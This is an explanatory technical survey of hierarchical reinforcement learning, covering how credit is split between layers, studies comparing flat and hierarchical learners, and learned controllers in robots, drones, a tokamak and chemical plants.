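The two-route example shows the main strength of Hierarchical Actor-Critic and a risk. When the robot gets lost on route A, the hindsight record shows where it ended up, so the failure doesn't count against route A. Only the tests lower the route's value. The upper layer is therefore more likely to keep choosing A, and the lower layer gets the practice it needs. But if the lower layer drives perfectly and a door on the route is locked four times out of five, the hindsight records leave out those failures too, as if practice could prevent them.

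The upper layer's reward also has to ignore how the robot reached a place, because a perfect lower layer might have taken a different path. A collision or wasted energy on the way therefore does not reduce the upper layer's reward for the command. If these matter for a particular machine, the designer has to handle them in the lower layer's reward or outside the learning system.

### Learning both layers from recordings

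Neither method has solved the problem. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (Daval, Peri and colleagues, 2026) still describes the changing lower layer as a core challenge, and reports that many newer methods train the layers more separately. Some learn offline, from a fixed set of recordings.

HIQL, the offline method that Daval and colleagues build on, trains both layers on short segments of recordings. The upper layer learns to propose the state at the end of a segment as a subgoal, and the lower layer learns the recorded actions that led there. Both give more weight to segments that brought the robot closer to its goal. Like a hindsight action record, HIQL treats the state the robot reached as the command. Changes in the lower layer cannot make the recordings outdated, because the recordings are fixed. However, they do not show whether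 the trained lower layer can reach the subgoals the upper layer proposes.

Daval and colleagues added to HIQL a method called CARL, which recognises when the same sequence of actions would work in different places, such as a humanoid robot standing up anywhere in a maze. HIQL performed better with CARL on 20 of 22 tasks in which the learner received the robot's state directly, and on 13 of 14 in which it received images. In a small test with 20 identical rooms, both versions trained in four. HIQL alone then succeeded in 8 of the other 16, and HIQL with CARL succeeded in 12. These gains come from reusing skills and depend on recordings that cover the necessary movements. The method does not help a robot that has to explore for itself.

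### Passing value down

Freezing, relabelling and hindsight all leave the lower layer with a reward for obeying commands. Siyuan Li and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, instead reward the lower layer according to how much the upper layer's prospects improved while it carried out a command. This improvement is called the advantage:

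A = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the upper layer's estimate of the return when it issues the command, and V(s′) is its estimate when the command ends. R is the task reward collected while the command runs, and γ is the discount for one command. The method divides A equally among the lower layer's steps.

Suppose the upper layer predicts a return of 5 when it commands the delivery robot to cross the hall. The crossing takes ten steps and gives a total reward of −1, and the far side has a value of 10. With γ = 0.9, the advantage is −1 + 9 − 5 = 3, so the lower layer receives a reward of 0.3 per step. If the robot instead ends up in a corner with a value of 4, the advantage is −1 + 3.6 − 5 = −2.4, and the lower layer receives −0.24 per step.

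The rewards over a whole run are consistent with the overall task. If each advantage is discounted to the start of the run and the values are held fixed, the intermediate values cancel, and the sum is the return from the task minus V at the start. The lower layer can therefore increase its total only by increasing the return from the task. It also receives this reward after every command instead of only at the end of the run.

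In the two-door room, this would spare the designer from calculating a bonus by hand. Suppose there is no discount and the robot currently leaves by the near door, so the upper layer's estimate is −13. Leaving by the near door again gives an advantage of −3 − 10 + 13 = 0, while the far door gives −5 − 4 + 13 = 4, so the exit controller learns to use the far door. If the controller beyond the near door later finds a shortcut and needs only 5 steps, the upper layer's estimate for that door rises to −5, and the near door becomes the better choice.

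For this to work, the upper layer needs accurate values for both doors, so the robot must have used each of them often enough. When rewards are rare, all the system's values may be close to zero until it first succeeds at the task, and until then the lower layer receives no useful reward. The lower layer's reward also changes whenever the upper layer revises its estimates, which adds non-stationarity that a fixed reward for obedience avoids.

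The advantage gives the lower layer no incentive to follow the upper layer's commands, and neither does a large share of the overall reward. If the upper layer's command is "leave by the near door" and the lower layer uses the far one, the lower layer still receives the larger advantage.

### Comparing groups of attempts

An advantage measures how much better a result was than expected. Estimating what to expect requires a value function, which is expensive to train for a large language model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from 2024, instead makes several attempts at the same task and uses their average score as the expectation. As *Mosaic* (2026) explains, it takes its baseline directly from the scores of the group. For attempt k, the advantage is

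Aₖ = (Rₖ − mean) / standard deviation

The model then becomes more likely to repeat the choices it made in attempts that scored above the average.

*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extended this to a hierarchy with a method called M-GRPO. A main agent plans how to answer a question and writes the final answer. It can call a subagent, which searches the web, visits pages and reports its findings. The two agents start as copies of the same model, then train separately on their own servers.

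The agents receive different rewards. The main agent earns 0.1 for an answer in the required format and 0.9 for a correct one. The subagent earns

R_sub = 0.1 r_format + 0.4 r_main + 0.5 r_expert

where r_main is 1 if the main agent's final answer was correct, and r_expert is another language model's rating of how well the subagent did its subtask. An output in the wrong format earns nothing for either agent. The rating makes use of a benefit of hierarchies that Klissarov and colleagues describe: once a task consists of separate segments, it is easier to tell whether the system completed a given one, and this narrows the search for mistakes.

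For each question, the system makes eight attempts. Suppose two produce the correct answer and all eight have the right format. The main agent then scores 1 twice and 0.1 six times, with an average of 0.325 and a standard deviation of about 0.39. The two successful attempts each have an advantage of about 1.73, and the other six each have an advantage of about −0.58. Every step in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a poor decision in a successful attempt counts as a good one.

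The subagent has a separate average, taken over all its work in the eight attempts. The table shows four equally common cases, with illustrative ratings between 0 and 1.

| Final answer | Rating of the subagent's work | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Correct | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.20 | −1.41 |

Poor work is still rewarded slightly when the final answer is correct, and good work is penalized slightly when the answer is wrong. The Kimi Team froze its subagents because of this ambiguity. The rating reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it, because with these weights the rating has to differ by more than 0.8 to outweigh the final result.

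Hong and colleagues consider the balance between the two weights crucial. If the final answer counts for too much, the subagent's reward mostly reflects what the main agent did, while too much weight on the rating may teach the subagent to get high ratings without helping to answer the question. Their ablation experiments do not vary the weights, so the best balance remains unknown.

The main agent may call the subagent twice in one attempt and ten times in another, but training needs batches of a fixed size. Hong and colleagues use eight subagent runs from each attempt, duplicating some at random if there are fewer and dropping some if there are more. A run from an attempt with two calls therefore counts four times on average. The subagent's average score also combines subtasks of different difficulty, because the main agent may ask for different things in each attempt. An easy search can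 score above the average even if the subagent did not perform unusually well.

In their main experiment, Hong and colleagues compared training both agents, training only the main agent while the subagent stayed frozen, and training a single agent that had the subagent's tools. All three systems first learned the answer format on simple questions, and the team froze the subagent only for the harder second stage. Every 25 training steps, they tested the systems on GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA, three sets of questions that require web searches or other tools. Training both agents outperformed freezing the subagent on all three sets throughout the second stage. The single agent earned the lowest reward during training.

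This is direct evidence against freezing, but it is limited. Hong and colleagues present the results as curves averaged over three test runs of the same trained models, which do not show how much the outcome would vary if training were repeated. Updating both agents also takes more computation than updating one. In a further experiment, a version that matched the two agents' data more closely did better than an earlier version that trained on older data, which fits the convergence theorem's requirement for current data.

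*Kimi K2.5* appeared three months later but still used frozen subagents. The Kimi Team did not report a comparison with subagents that kept learning, so the two results do not contradict each other. Its system also directs far more subagents, which makes each one's contribution harder to work out. Hong and colleagues tested only one kind of subagent and used a second model to rate its work. Whether joint training would remain stable with 100 subagents is an open question.

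Other designs give the upper layer a more detailed reward. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) trains a supervising agent for medical questions by group comparison, and scores both its choice of subagents and the final result. This helps separate a bad choice of subagent from a mistake in the answer, but someone has to define which choices were right.

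Group comparison also needs several attempts at the same task from the same starting point. This is easy to arrange in a simulator or with a set of written questions, but a vehicle on a public road cannot repeat a junction eight times in identical traffic. Even for software agents, *Mosaic* points out that most versions of GRPO treat each attempt as one continuous session, which no longer fits agents whose work spans several sessions.

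The table compares the five methods.

| Method | Who learns | Whose data are altered | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | One layer at a time | Nobody's | The frozen layer can already do what the task will require |
| Relabelling (HIRO) | Both layers | The upper layer's: a new command replaces the old one | Some command would make the current lower layer repeat the old actions |
| Hindsight (Hierarchical Actor-Critic) | All layers | All layers': the state reached replaces the goal, and in the upper layers also the command | The lower layers will eventually reach on purpose what they reached by accident |
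| Passing value down (advantage-based rewards) | Both layers | Nobody's records, but the lower layer's reward depends on the upper layer's estimates | The upper layer's estimates are accurate |
| Group comparison (M-GRPO) | Main agent and subagent | The subagent's: some runs are duplicated or dropped | The system can repeat a task several times, and the ratings of subtasks are reliable |

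## Does a hierarchy of learners do better than a single learner?

Training a flat learner avoids the problem of dividing credit between layers. Klissarov and colleagues point out that if the learner receives the full state, no hierarchy can outperform the best flat policy. A hierarchy can therefore help only by learning a good policy sooner, or by learning one where a flat learner fails. Researchers have claimed three main advantages of this kind, and an experiment can test each separately.

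- Shorter decision horizons: the upper layer makes fewer decisions, so value has fewer steps to travel back from a distant reward. To test this, an experimenter can give a flat learner another way of passing value back several steps at once.
- Better exploration: a random command moves a robot further than random motor actions do. If a robot takes 100 steps of 1 cm and picks a new direction each time, it typically ends up about 10 cm from where it started. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it ends up about 32 cm away. To test this, an experimenter can train a flat learner on the experience that a hierarchy has collected, so that both learn from the same exploration.
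- Reuse of skills: a lower layer that has learned to open one door may be able to open others. The test is to train the system in some places and try it in new ones.

A hierarchy may also be easier for people to understand, but comparisons of success rates don't measure this.

### Exploration in the ant tasks

In the late 2010s, hierarchies succeeded on several simulated tasks where flat learners made almost no progress. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated the reasons in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using four tasks for the ant robot. Depending on the task, the robot had to walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor, push a block aside to reach a target, push a small block to a target, or push a small block through a maze. The main hierarchy was HIRO, in which both layers keep learning. Its commands were positions relative to the robot.

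HIRO's upper layer issued a command every ten steps and also learned from ten-step stretches of experience. Nachum and colleagues varied these two lengths separately. Learning from stretches longer than one step was crucial on two tasks, but lengthening them further gave no clear benefit. Holding each command for longer during exploration tended to help on three tasks. Even with a new command at every step, the hierarchy often made progress where flat learners made almost none, so the length of its commands could not fully explain its advantage.

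The next experiment added a flat learner that trained alongside the hierarchy. It took 30 per cent of its training data from the hierarchy's experience and the rest from its own. In some versions it also used multi-step returns, which replace the fresh estimate in the Q-learning update with

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state n steps later. The formula is the same as for an option that lasts n steps, but the learner still chooses a single motor action at each step. A reward 1,000 steps away reaches the first action after 1,000 successive updates with n = 1, and after 20 with n = 50.

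With three-step returns, this flat learner performed about as well as the hierarchy on three tasks and slightly worse in the U-shaped corridor. Learning in terms of positions instead of joint torques therefore made little difference once the flat learner had good experience. A flat learner that used multi-step returns but gathered experience through its own exploration still made almost no progress.

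Nachum and colleagues then tried to produce good experience without a hierarchy, in two ways:

- Explore & Exploit used two flat policies. One learned to earn the task reward, and the other learned to reach randomly chosen positions. Every few steps, the system picked one of them at random to control the robot, choosing the first 80 per cent of the time.
- Switching Ensemble used five flat policies that all learned from the task reward, and switched between them at random.

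Explore & Exploit matched the hierarchy on every task except the block maze, and Switching Ensemble matched it on every task except the one with the block in the way. So on each task, at least one of the two methods did as well as the hierarchy. Both usually worked better when a policy kept control for several steps.

These systems contained two or five policies, so they were not quite single learners. Performance dropped when Nachum and colleagues merged the policies into one network with several outputs, and also when they merged HIRO's layers. Explore & Exploit also benefited because its designers had the exploring policy practise reaching positions on the floor, which these tasks require. The study tested only a few designs from that time, all with commands of fixed length, and did not test whether skills transfer to other tasks.

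Its main result agrees with earlier work. Nachum and colleagues report that in 2008 Jong, Hester and Stone also identified exploration as a key benefit of options, although the options had to be specially designed. Most of the other gains came from reusing stored experience, which a flat learner can also do.

### Learning from a billion recorded steps

When every learner trains on the same recordings, exploration cannot explain why one does better. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) compared flat and hierarchical learners this way on four simulated tasks. In three of them, a robot arm had to rearrange eight cubes, solve a 20-button puzzle or solve a 24-button puzzle. In the fourth, a humanoid had to walk through a giant maze. Scripts generated up to a billion steps of recordings for each task, 1,000 times the usual amount. The recordings showed random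 activity, such as moving a random cube or walking to a random point, and the learners had to work out from them how to reach any given goal.

The comparison left out many practical difficulties. The learners received exact states instead of camera images, and Park and colleagues removed test goals that might have required going beyond the recordings.

Four standard flat methods did poorly even with a billion steps of recorded data. None solved all four tasks, and all scored zero on the cube task. Park and colleagues made one method's network up to 35 times larger, which helped on some tasks but not on the cube task. On easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, the same methods generally improved with more data, so problems with the recordings or the software probably didn't cause the poor results.

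Park and colleagues suspected that the length of the tasks was the cause and tested this with a simulated combination lock. The lock is a row of states, each with two possible actions, one of which is correct. The correct action moves the learner forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The learner receives a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the end.

One experiment compared two flat learners on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. The first learner updated its values from the next step, and the second from 64 steps ahead. On the longest lock, value has to pass through about 4,096 updates for the first learner but only 64 for the second. Each update relies on a later estimate that is slightly wrong, so errors can build up. If every update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total would be about 41 for the first learner and 0.64 for the second. At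 the start of the lock, the correct action is only one step better than the wrong one, so an error of 41 could easily hide the difference.

The measurements fit this explanation. The one-step learner's success fell faster than the 64-step learner's as the lock grew longer, and its errors were larger further from the end. A larger network or a lower learning rate helped little. Both learners were flat, so hierarchy did not cause the 64-step learner's advantage.

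Park and colleagues distinguish this value horizon from a policy horizon. Even with perfect value estimates, a policy must learn which motor action suits each combination of state and distant goal. In a maze, the right action depends on the whole layout. A hierarchy splits this problem between an upper layer, which learns which nearby subgoal leads towards the goal, and a lower layer, which learns only how to reach nearby subgoals.

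They then tested methods that shorten one or both horizons. Their own method, SHARSA, shortens both. Its upper layer proposes 32 subgoals similar to those the recordings reached 25 or 50 steps later, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Its lower layer imitates the recorded actions that led to such a subgoal. A variant, double SHARSA, also uses estimated values to choose among possible motor actions.

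The table shows success rates in per cent after training on 100 million steps. The maze figures for SHARSA and double SHARSA are averages of the results for the five test goals.

| Method | Layers | Horizon shortened | Cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 | Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Imitation with subgoals | 2 | Policy | 26 | 6 | 4 | 27 |
| SAC+BC | 1 | Neither | 0 | 19 | 14 | 36 |
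| SAC+BC with multi-step returns | 1 | Value | 0 | 71 | 21 | 91 |
| HIQL | 2 | Policy | 8 | 9 | 9 | 76 |
| SHARSA | 2 | Both | 36 | 96 | 64 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | 2 | Both | 22 | 94 | 72 | 68 |

SAC+BC is a flat method that combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the recordings. Multi-step returns raised its success rate from 19 to 71 per cent on the smaller puzzle and from 36 to 91 per cent in the maze, where it outperformed every hierarchy. Much of the gain in these two tasks therefore does not require a second layer.

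Every flat learner failed on the cubes, including the one with multi-step returns. Adding subgoals to plain imitation raised its success rate from 0 to 26 per cent, the clearest evidence in the study that a hierarchical policy helps in itself. But the cube task remained mostly unsolved, and SHARSA's 36 per cent success rate came almost entirely from three of the five test goals.

The puzzle results are harder to interpret. SHARSA did better than the flat learner that used multi-step returns, but it also used a more flexible kind of policy and a different way of learning values. Park and colleagues did not test a flat learner that combined those features with multi-step returns, so the difference may not be due entirely to the second layer.

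More data did not always help. With a billion steps of data, the flat learner with multi-step returns improved from 21 to 36 per cent on the larger puzzle, but SHARSA fell from 36 to 21 per cent on the cubes. No method mastered all four tasks.

### Reusing skills from stored data

Neither study tested whether a skill learned in one place works in another. Daval and colleagues tested this in 2026 with CARL, their addition to HIQL. HIQL's lower layer normally receives the robot's location as part of its state, so it may learn to walk round each corner of a maze separately.

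CARL trains two networks on short segments of recordings. One converts the start and end of a segment into a code, and the other does the same for the actions in between. For each segment, training increases

exp(m/τ) / Σ exp(mⱼ/τ)

where m measures how well the segment's two codes match, mⱼ measures how well its start-and-end code matches the action code of segment j in the same batch, and τ controls how sharply the formula separates good matches from poor ones. If the segment's own actions have a match of 2, two others have matches of 1 and 0, and τ is 1, the result is about 0.67. Training pushes it towards 1. Pairs of states that require similar actions end up with similar codes, even in different parts of the maze, and the lower layer receives such a code as its command.

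Daval and colleagues first tested this in five identical rooms. The system learned a task in one room and then had to solve it in the others. HIQL alone failed, while HIQL with CARL succeeded in every room. However, CARL's networks had trained on recordings from all five rooms, so only the policy had not been trained on the other four. In the larger test with 20 rooms, CARL helped, but the system did not solve the task in every new room.

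On the benchmark that Park and colleagues also used, CARL improved HIQL by at least 10 per cent on giant mazes, 17 per cent on the smaller cube tasks and 28 per cent on the smaller puzzles. It also improved a two-layer imitation method on all 21 tasks tested. These results show that a hierarchy benefits from recognising where it can reuse a skill, but not that it outperforms a flat learner, because both systems in each comparison were hierarchical.

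### Why the results are compatible

The ant robots had to find useful experience for themselves, so a method that explored better had a large advantage. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, the recordings already contained useful experience. Multi-step returns pass a reward back faster, which only helps if the learner's data contain the reward. The difference in data may also explain why they helped a flat learner very little when it explored alone in the ant tasks, but a lot in the humanoid maze.

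The tasks also differed in length and variety. Three-step returns worked best for the flat learner in the ant tasks, while Park and colleagues used returns over 25 or 50 steps and recordings of 1,000 to 4,000 steps. Their learners also had to reach many different goals, which makes the policy harder to learn. A flat policy could therefore succeed at making an ant push one block but fail at rearranging eight cubes.

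The amount of data also affects which learner does better, but not always in the same direction. In the humanoid maze, double SHARSA succeeded 53 per cent of the time with a million recorded steps, compared with 1 per cent for the flat learner with multi-step returns. With 10 million steps they were nearly equal, at 85 and 82 per cent, and with 100 million the flat learner was well ahead. Klissarov and colleagues similarly describe hierarchies as typically learning from less experience but reaching somewhat lower final performance. On the smaller puzzle, however, plain SAC+BC reached 17 per cent with a million steps, while every hierarchy scored zero.

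A fair test of a new hierarchy should therefore compare it with a flat learner that uses multi-step returns and learns from equally good experience. Many earlier comparisons, including the one for the box-pushing robot OBELIX, lacked such a baseline.

### What a hierarchy costs

The upper layer can only use solutions its commands can express. In the humanoid maze, SHARSA's subgoals are positions on the floor, so the upper layer can send the humanoid to a corner but cannot command it to arrive already turning into the next corridor. The lower layer might happen to do this, but a flat policy could learn to do it because it would save time later.

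SHARSA's lower layer also copies the recordings. If they contain only a 50-step detour between two points that are 30 steps apart, the layer will learn the detour. Multi-step returns cause a similar problem for a flat learner, because its value estimates reflect the detour. Double SHARSA reduces the problem by choosing among possible motor actions, but it did worse than SHARSA on the cube tasks.

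A hierarchy wastes experience when it learns the same skill more than once. In a building with 20 identical rooms, a lower layer that treats every location as different may have to learn how to leave each room separately. A designer can remove location from the layer's state, but the layer then cannot adapt to a room with a wet floor unless it can detect the water.

Finding useful skills also takes computation and often extra experience, and Klissarov and colleagues argue that savings on later tasks must make up for this. In Manenti and Iannelli's grid world, the savings would make up for the pretraining by the third new target if each target saved as much as the first. A badly chosen set of skills might never produce enough savings, because it can make exploration worse than having no skills.

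## Which layers learn in machines in use today?

A hierarchy can also have practical advantages that success rates do not measure. Engineers at ETH Zurich considered training a single policy to make a delivery robot both walk and navigate, which would have been simpler to set up. They chose two layers instead, so that separate teams could develop them at the same time and later projects could reuse the walking controller. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Science Robotics*, reports tests of this robot in Zurich and Seville.

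Humanoid robots, racing drones and chemical plants also use learned controllers, at different levels of the control hierarchy. The evidence for these controllers ranges from peer-reviewed field tests to company announcements.

### Two learned layers on a delivery robot

The robot has four legs with a powered wheel on each, so it can drive along a pavement and climb stairs. At the top of its hierarchy, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds a route on a map that a person has prepared. A learned navigation layer receives two waypoints on the route and sets a target velocity 10 times a second. Below it, a learned locomotion layer sets the joint positions and wheel speeds 50 times a second.

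Lee and colleagues trained the two layers one after the other, entirely in simulation:

1. A "teacher" policy learned by reinforcement learning to follow random velocity commands on rough ground. It received information that a real robot would not have, such as noise-free measurements of the terrain.
2. A "student" policy learned to imitate the teacher using only the noisy sensor readings available on the real robot. This became the locomotion layer.
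3. The team froze the locomotion layer and trained the navigation layer on top of it by reinforcement learning.

The delivery robot's developers also tried training the two layers in turns afterwards, but the gains were marginal and they left this step out. More training may have added so little because the locomotion layer had already practised random commands on many kinds of terrain. In the simulated ant tasks, by contrast, a frozen lower layer did worse on difficult courses than one that kept learning.

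In the Glattpark district of Zurich, the robot covered 8.3 km and visited 13 destinations at an average speed of 1.68 m/s. Mapping the 245 by 345 m area included about 90 minutes of laser scanning. People intervened in three types of situations. They stopped the robot as a precaution when children were in its way, started a new route search when tall grass had overgrown a path since the scan, and helped when the robot lost track of its position in places with few distinctive features, such as long corridors. The last two problems came from the map and the positioning system, not the learned layers.

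Lee and colleagues also compared their navigation layer with a conventional planner in a simulated copy of a real site. Each made ten runs with the same locomotion layer. The robot's velocity differed from the commanded velocity by an average of 0.24 m/s with the learned navigation layer and 0.45 m/s with the planner. Only the robot with the learned layer completed all its runs without a collision. Lee and colleagues explain that the planner computed paths as if the robot would follow them exactly, whereas the navigation layer had trained with the real locomotion layer and its delays.

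Ten runs on one course are a small sample, and the planner's designers built it for walking robots without wheels. The navigation layer normally keeps a record of the last 20 positions it has passed, spaced 50 cm apart. A version without this record failed more often than the planner, so learning alone did not give the layer its advantage.

### Five skills under one navigation layer

In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues gave a four-legged robot five separate locomotion policies, for walking, jumping, climbing up, climbing down and crouching. These details come from the preprint. A journal version followed in 2024.

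Each policy trained in simulation on its own kind of obstacle, with its own rewards. To keep the climbing-down policy from learning to leap off the top of a box, which could damage a real robot, the designers ended any training attempt in which the feet hit the ground too hard.

They then froze all five policies and trained a navigation layer on top. Five times a second, it selects one of the policies and sends it a target position, a heading and a time limit. The selected policy sets the joint positions 50 times a second. Because the navigation layer had trained with the actual policies, it learned their limits. The taller a box was, the more often it sent the robot on a detour, and it switched to the detour at lower heights for climbing up than for climbing down.

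The table compares it with a fixed sequence of skills and targets that a person worked out for each course. Each success rate comes from 1,000 simulated runs, with obstacles close in difficulty to the hardest ones in training.

| Course | Learned navigation layer | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered boxes | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| Winding platform | 96.3% | 60.9% |
| Straight line of obstacles | 97.6% | 75.3% |

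The learned layer's advantage was therefore small on one course and large on the other two. The evidence from the real robot consists of individual runs, indoors and outdoors, at up to 2 m/s. In one run, the robot fell off a box, stood up and finished the course.

The navigation layer also used the skills in ways their designers had not planned. In narrow places it selected the jumping policy to turn the robot on the spot, because that policy had learned to turn in tight spaces before a jump.

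Hoeller and colleagues warn that changing one of the system's eight neural networks may mean retraining others. If a skill starts to move the robot differently, what the navigation layer learned about that skill's limits is out of date. Engineers can place a new navigation layer on top of an old locomotion layer, but they cannot safely replace the locomotion layer without retraining the navigation layer.

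Research on both kinds of robot has continued. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about another wheeled-legged robot. *Acrobotics* (2025) and *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) are about agile movement on four legs.

### Learned balance in a humanoid

Figure, a US company, builds humanoid robots for homes and workplaces. In 2026 it announced Helix 02, a control system with three levels, each of which includes learned components. All the numbers below come from the company.

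According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the top level interprets the scene and spoken or written instructions, such as "Carry the bowls to the counter". The middle level uses camera images, touch and joint readings to set targets for every joint 200 times a second. The lowest level, System 0, turns these targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

Figure describes reinforcement learning only for System 0. System 0 learned to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, training in over 200,000 parallel simulated environments. Figure's engineers did not write separate rewards for walking, turning and crouching. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

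In the main demonstration, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes without human help. It performs 61 separate actions, or about one every four seconds, while System 0 makes around 240,000 decisions. Figure does not report how many attempts it made or how often the robot succeeded, so the video shows that the robot can do the task but not how reliably. The company also says System 0 keeps every movement safe and stable, but it gives no measurements of falls or collisions.

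A policy can learn to control a whole humanoid without reinforcement learning. Boston Dynamics trains one for its Atlas robot on data collected while people operate the robot remotely. The operators use a conventional controller, which plans the robot's movements with a model of the robot. The trained policy takes in images, joint readings and written instructions, and sends commands to the whole robot 30 times a second.

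### What a learned layer should command

When a learned layer controls another layer, the designer has to decide what its commands mean. Lee and colleagues considered letting the two layers develop their own numerical code during training, which would have been simpler and more flexible. They preferred target velocities because both teams could work to a known definition. Helix 02 uses both kinds of command. Its top level sends a learned code to the middle level, which sends System 0 joint targets that an engineer can compare with the actual joint positions.

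A command also needs enough detail. When Hoeller and colleagues removed the heading from their navigation layer's commands, success rates fell on the course where the robot had to turn repeatedly. Removing the time limit hurt performance on the longer courses, because the navigation layer could no longer make the robot hurry over easy obstacles and slow down for risky ones.

At the bottom of the hierarchy, the designer can let the learned policy control the motors directly or place a conventional controller between the two. In the racing drone Swift, which Elia Kaufmann and colleagues presented in 2023, the learned policy commands the total thrust and how fast the drone should rotate about each axis, and a conventional controller calculates what each rotor has to do.

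*A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann et al., 2022) compared policies that issue commands at different levels. Policies that commanded thrust and rotation rates transferred more reliably from simulation to a real drone than policies that set the thrust of each rotor. A likely reason is that a conventional rate controller measures the drone's rotation and corrects it. If one rotor is slightly weaker than in the simulator, the controller compensates, whereas a policy that sets each rotor's thrust must compensate itself.

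A tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic fields and normally uses several nested controllers to keep the plasma in position and in shape. In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues replaced these controllers with one learned policy that commands the magnetic coils directly, and tested it on a research tokamak in Switzerland. The policy is in effect a flat learner, and its training depends on a simulator that accurately predicts how the plasma responds to the coils.

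### Two valves at a chemical plant

The robots, the drone and the tokamak were research projects or demonstrations. A learned controller has been in routine use for more than four years at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, according to Control Global's 2026 trade article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, which makes the controller, sponsored the article. The plant belonged to JSR when the project began and now belongs to ENEOS Materials.

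The controller operates part of a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The column runs on waste heat from other processes, and steam makes up the shortfall. Using more waste heat saves steam, but changes in the weather and the raw material disturb the liquid level in the column, which can spoil the product. *From Automation to Autonomy*, a Yokogawa presentation (Chai, 2026), identifies the two valves involved as waste-heat recovery valves. Operators adjusted them by hand, about every 15 minutes, after attempts with rules and with model-based control had failed.

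The learned controller took over these two valves. Control Global reports that Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa users' conference that the company did not want to replace conventional controllers where they already worked well. The learned controller therefore replaced a person's repeated adjustments rather than the plant's whole control system.

Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes three ways of using a learned system in a plant. It can suggest settings to an operator, send targets to conventional controllers, or set the valves itself. The Yokkaichi controller does the last of these, which gives it the least protection from a conventional layer below. The companies introduced it in stages:

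1. They built a simulator of the column from design information and plant data, and the controller learned there. Chai puts the training at just 30 to 40 learning cycles.
2. Engineers checked its decisions against past and live data, including how it would have acted during earlier problems. If they could not explain its behaviour, they sent it back for more training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system.
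4. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, it set the valves itself for 35 days without a break.

No operator had to take over during those 35 days, and all of the product met its specification. Fixed rules limited what the controller could do, and operators could switch it off and return to normal operation. The plant also kept its existing alarms, emergency shutdown and interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold.

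The off switch works only if people are willing to use it. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the trial to ask if they could stop the controller, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Unfamiliar behaviour may be a good solution or the start of a fault, and an operator who has to decide quickly may not be able to tell which.

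ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of further testing through summer and winter. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40 per cent less steam to keep the liquid level steady than manual control had. The figure does not show how the controller would compare with a better conventional one.

All of these results come from the two companies or from an article that one of them sponsored. Yokogawa also cites two academic papers on the algorithm, but they concern a simulated plant that makes a different chemical. The long period of use is still meaningful evidence, because plant operators have little reason to keep a controller that regularly spoils the product. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, which may not have happened yet, or the other safeguards may have caught them.

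Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm at a larger site, the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated learned controllers now run the process that removes acid gases from natural gas. The company again trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions. In initial results, the process used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5 per cent less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa published these figures. The company does not explain how the controllers coordinate, so it is unclear whether any of them commands another.

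### Learning before and after deployment

The table shows where the learned part sits in each system and what kind of evidence supports it.

| System | Above the learned part | Learned part | Below it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Route planner | Navigation and locomotion | Motors | Peer-reviewed field trial |
| Parkour robot | Target set by a person | Navigation and five skills | Motors | Simulated tests and research demonstrations |
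| Helix 02 | Instructions from a person | All three levels, the lowest by reinforcement learning | Motors | Company demonstration |
| Swift | Race course | One policy | Conventional rate controller | Peer-reviewed research trial |
| Tokamak | Desired plasma shape and position | One policy | Magnetic coils | Peer-reviewed research trial |
| Yokkaichi plant | Operators and fixed limits | One policy | Two valves | Routine use, company accounts |
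| Fadhili plant | Operators and existing safety functions | Several policies | Gas-treatment equipment | In operation, company's initial figures |

In these seven well-known systems, learning occurs at every level except long-range route planning. The system with the longest record of routine use has only one learned controller, which sets two valves. The two walking robots, in which one layer trained by reinforcement learning commands another, were research projects. Seven systems are too few to show what is typical, but none of them has such a pair of layers in long-term commercial use.

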